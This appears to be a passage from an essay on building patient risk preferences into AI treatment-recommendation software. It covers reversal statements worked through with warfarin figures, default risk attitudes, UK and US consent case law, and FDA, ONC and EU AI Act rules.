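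Readers may ignore the label. There is little evidence either way, and US officials have cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness as a reason to drop a similar disclosure. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, worries that hospitals and developers might treat telling patients about a clinician's use of AI as having done their duty, and so avoid blame for using an unsuitable system. A hospital that over-treated a patient could use a values label in the same way. Hatherley does, however, count documents that inform clinicians about a system's limits among the useful precautions.

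Somebody would also have to maintain the label. Basu reports the proposal's conclusion that no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. An independent organisation would be as hard to find. The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon's AWS and Palantir among the supporters of the conference where participants worked on the framework, and OpenAI partly funded VALUEPRISM. This support need not have influenced either project, but a permanent labelling body could hardly be independent if it relied on money from the companies whose products it labels.

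### A statement beside each recommendation

A recommendation could include a statement of which patient preference would reverse it. A patient who reads only that a system "leans conservative" does not know whether telling it more about herself would change its advice to her.

Suppose a woman with atrial fibrillation has a 3 in 100 chance of a stroke over the next two years without treatment. If the figures the Nova Scotia interviewers used apply to her, warfarin will cut that chance to about 1 in 100 and raise her chance of a severe bleed from 3 in 100 to 5 in 100. Per 100 people like her, it would prevent about 2 strokes and cause 2 severe bleeds. If a stroke counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe bleed as b units, warfarin is better only if b is below 1.

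Suppose the software assumes that a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed, so b is 0.5. Warfarin's net benefit is then 2 − 1 = 1 stroke per 100 people. That benefit has to outweigh the nuisance of the drug, which includes regular blood tests. Her statement could read:

> The suggested treatment is warfarin. Over two years, about 3 in 100 people like you have a stroke without warfarin, and about 1 in 100 with it. About 3 in 100 have a severe bleed without it, and about 5 in 100 with it. This suggestion assumes that a stroke would be twice as bad for you as a severe bleed. Going without warfarin would suit you better if a severe bleed seems as bad to you as a stroke, or if you would rather accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of a stroke than take the drug and have the blood tests it requires.

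The statement leaves out risk attitude, which makes no difference in this case. If nobody has both a stroke and a bleed, 94 people in 100 have neither, with or without warfarin. The drug only replaces strokes with bleeds, so the first reversal point stays at b = 1 however cautious the patient is.

Her risk attitude affects how much nuisance she should put up with. With the cautious risk function r(p) = p², warfarin's net benefit rises from 0.01 to 0.0196 units. But a cautious person also gives more weight to an extra chance of a stroke, so a 1 in 100 chance now counts as 0.0199 units, almost the same as the net benefit. Because the statement describes the nuisance as a chance of a stroke, her answer already includes her caution. A developer who asked her to rate the blood tests out of 10 would have to measure her risk attitude separately.

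Among 100 patients who each have a 12 in 100 chance of a stroke, warfarin prevents 8 strokes and causes 2 bleeds, so it is the better choice unless a patient considers a bleed more than four times as bad as a stroke. Few patients do, and including that fact in the statement could spare them a difficult conversation. The method is harder to use with more outcomes because many combinations of preferences might reverse the advice. The software would have to pick the one or two reversals patients are most likely to care about, and that choice could be biased.

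### From question to override

A reversal statement lets a patient object to an assumption, but deferring to her also requires the doctor or the software to first try to find out what she wants.

The software should ask the patient about her risk tolerance before showing its recommendation, since she may fit her answer to advice she has already seen. It should ask about the choice she faces and give the chances both as the number of people who have a stroke and as the number who do not. It can skip the question if no reasonable answer would change the advice. Otherwise, it should ask how careful she wants her doctor to be on her behalf.

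The doctor should then check that she endorses her answer. If she says a severe bleed would be worse than a stroke, the doctor could explain that this favours going without warfarin, which means about 2 more strokes per 100 people like her, and ask whether she is comfortable with that. She may have been picturing a fatal haemorrhage, although most of these bleeds are not fatal. Or she may say that fear always puts her off new drugs and she wishes it didn't, in which case Makins would have the doctor set that fear aside. If she stands by her answer, the doctor should use it rather than pressure her by repeating the check until she agrees with them.

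The software then makes its recommendation and identifies the answer it used. Basu's trials showed that a language model's own report of what it used is unreliable, so a developer could run the same case with the opposite preference, several times if the output varies, and compare the results. If the advice doesn't change, the software should tell the patient that her preference made no difference. That may be reasonable, but she can then ask why.

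The patient should also see the alternative. VALUEPRISM suggests that discussing both sides is not enough. The models' written answers mentioned, on average, 86% of the ethical principles at stake on the two sides, though they tended to give more space to the side they chose. Yet they made nearly the same choice every time. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to pick an option, models still recommended one in about 99% of responses. A developer who wants the second option to remain a real choice will probably have to design the output to keep it open.

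If the patient chooses something else, the record should show the recommendation, the preference behind it, her choice and her reason. It should also show whether she or her doctor departed from the advice, so that the hospital can tell when a default is probably wrong for many patients and when doctors are often overriding what patients asked for. One override is weak evidence about a patient's other decisions, so the software should not rewrite her whole risk profile because of it.

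### When nobody has asked

Some patients will not have answered any questions, so the software needs a default. The main views recommend different ones. Thoma's choice between losing 2 years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18 shows how far apart they are:

| View | Default when nobody has asked | Advice in Thoma's case |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the patient | Best guess at this patient's attitude, after reasonable efforts to ask | Probably the certain loss, as most people are somewhat cautious |
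| Risk neutrality for all | Best average result | The gamble |
| Population standard | Typical attitude of the population | Probably the certain loss |
| Buchak's cautious default | Most cautious reasonable attitude | The certain loss |
| Permissive | Any reasonable attitude, including the doctor's | Either |
| Report probabilities only | None, though an adjustable cut-off needs a starting value | No advice |

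Anyone setting a population standard must choose which population it covers. Harvard Magazine reports that Kohane, when asked whether ethical codes for AI would have to vary by ZIP code, replied that models can and should be tuned to local differences. But people in the same area also disagree, as the Nova Scotia patients did. Another of Kohane's ideas, described in Mount Sinai's *AIHH Grand Rounds*, would help more. He suggests a model that flags when an individual case does not fit its general standard.

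The best default for an ordinary consultation is probably the way similar patients typically weigh risks and benefits, with a visible note that this is an assumption. Their doctors' weighing is no better justified as a substitute, and the most cautious attitude can be a poor guess for someone with little to lose. If the recommendation would reverse within the range of preferences that many patients hold, the software could list the options unranked and prompt the doctor to ask. Asking takes a few minutes and leaves the patient untreated in the meantime, so it suits a decision about warfarin better than one about sepsis.

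### Where deference stops

Some patients lack the capacity to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to show that they lack it. Software should therefore never treat an unusual risk attitude as a sign of incapacity. For patients who lack capacity, the Act requires decision-makers to act in their best interests and to consider their past and present wishes. A predicted preference could inform such a decision, but a doctor should not record it as something the patient said.

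A patient may also have misunderstood the odds, in which case her doctor should correct the misunderstanding and ask again. A capable adult can still refuse the treatment, even for reasons her doctor thinks are bad.

Requests for treatment are different because a patient cannot oblige a doctor to give treatment the doctor considers clinically inappropriate, as the English Court of Appeal held in *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005). This rule is easy to apply when a treatment cannot work, since no attitude to risk makes a zero chance worth taking. It is harder to apply when a treatment has a 1% chance of working, because a doctor who calls that futile is partly judging whether the chance is worth the suffering. The patient's own judgment on that question should count heavily.

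Patients can take risks with their own health, but they have no special claim to risk beds or money that others need. An intensive-care unit may have to turn away a patient who would accept treatment whatever the odds. The allocative part of the proposed label matters here because a recommender should not present a decision to save money as advice about what is best for the patient. Kohane estimates that a system-wide 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars.

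In an emergency there may be no time to ask the patient anything. The software then has to use a default, but it should check whether the patient has already recorded a refusal. Once the patient is stable, the doctor can ask about the remaining decisions.

### Consent law

The law of consent already requires doctors to discuss risks and alternatives, and it gives some weight to what the individual patient cares about. The leading UK case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was small, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought women who knew about it would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

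The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The second part of the test comes close to deferring to the patient about what to disclose, since a patient who dreads bleeding is entitled to hear about bleeds that others might consider insignificant.

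*McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the duty to tell patients about alternative treatments. A cardiologist had not offered an anti-inflammatory drug to a man with suspected inflammation around the heart, who later died. The Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgment. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor properly judges that four are reasonable, the doctor need not mention the other six. The risk attitude built into a recommender that helps to draw up this shortlist can therefore affect which treatments are on it before the patient has any say.

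In the United States, the standard for what a physician must disclose depends on the state. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals case from Washington, D.C., based the duty on what a patient needs to know to decide, and roughly half the states take this approach. Most others require what a reasonable physician would disclose. Even the patient-based standard usually refers to a reasonable person in the patient's position, so it offers less to someone with an unusual attitude to risk.

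None of these cases was about software. Hatherley rejects the argument that clinicians have a moral duty to disclose their use of AI because that use is material to the patient's decision. But even a patient who cares little whether software was involved may care a lot about what it assumed about her. A reversal statement would help a doctor meet the duties in *Montgomery*, because it sets out the risks, an alternative and the kind of patient who would prefer that alternative.

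### Rules for the software

US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device since 2016. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. In non-binding guidance reissued on January 29, FDA (2026) explained how it applies these conditions. The agency's page for the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed it as final in early September.

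Software that gives a doctor a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation can qualify for exemption from FDA's device rules. Software that recommends a single treatment does not qualify, but FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA could withdraw this concession, since such software still fails the legal test as the agency reads it.

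A preference-sensitive decision by definition has more than one appropriate option, so the guidance, taken literally, gives developers a good reason to show the alternative. FDA's own examples are less strict. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) includes software that uses the history, symptoms and clinical findings of people with chronic back pain to assign them to either conservative care or a surgical specialist. Many of these patients could reasonably choose either, but the example doesn't mention their preferences. Another example, a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, does use patient preferences.

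Software that advises patients directly counts as a medical device, although FDA does not enforce the rules for all such products. A developer who asks patients questions directly may therefore face more regulation than one who sends the same advice to a doctor. Software for urgent decisions also falls outside the exemption from device regulation, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to question the output. To allow independent review, FDA recommends disclosing the software's inputs, methods, data and test results, and any missing patient data. It also suggests showing how the software ranked the options, but does not specifically ask for the assumed outcome weights or risk attitude.

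In a separate federal rule, the health department's office for health technology (ONC, 2024) revised its certification criteria to cover decision support supplied with certified health-record software. According to Healthcare Dive's summary, developers had to let users see how a predictive tool should be used, its known risks and how they maintain it. These "model cards" could have been a natural place for a statement of values.

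The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed to abolish them. It published the proposal on December 29, 2025, with comments due by February 27, 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In late August 2026, ASTP/ONC still described the change as a proposal. A two-sentence reversal statement might still be useful even though the evidence for long technical cards is poor, but anyone who wants regulators to require one should first test whether it changes decisions.

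The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, which covers most software that informs treatment decisions. Developers of high-risk systems must enable users to interpret the output and to disregard or override it, and the systems must log events automatically. The Act does not require a recommender to follow a patient's risk attitude. Its right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not treatment advice in general. The original text applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.
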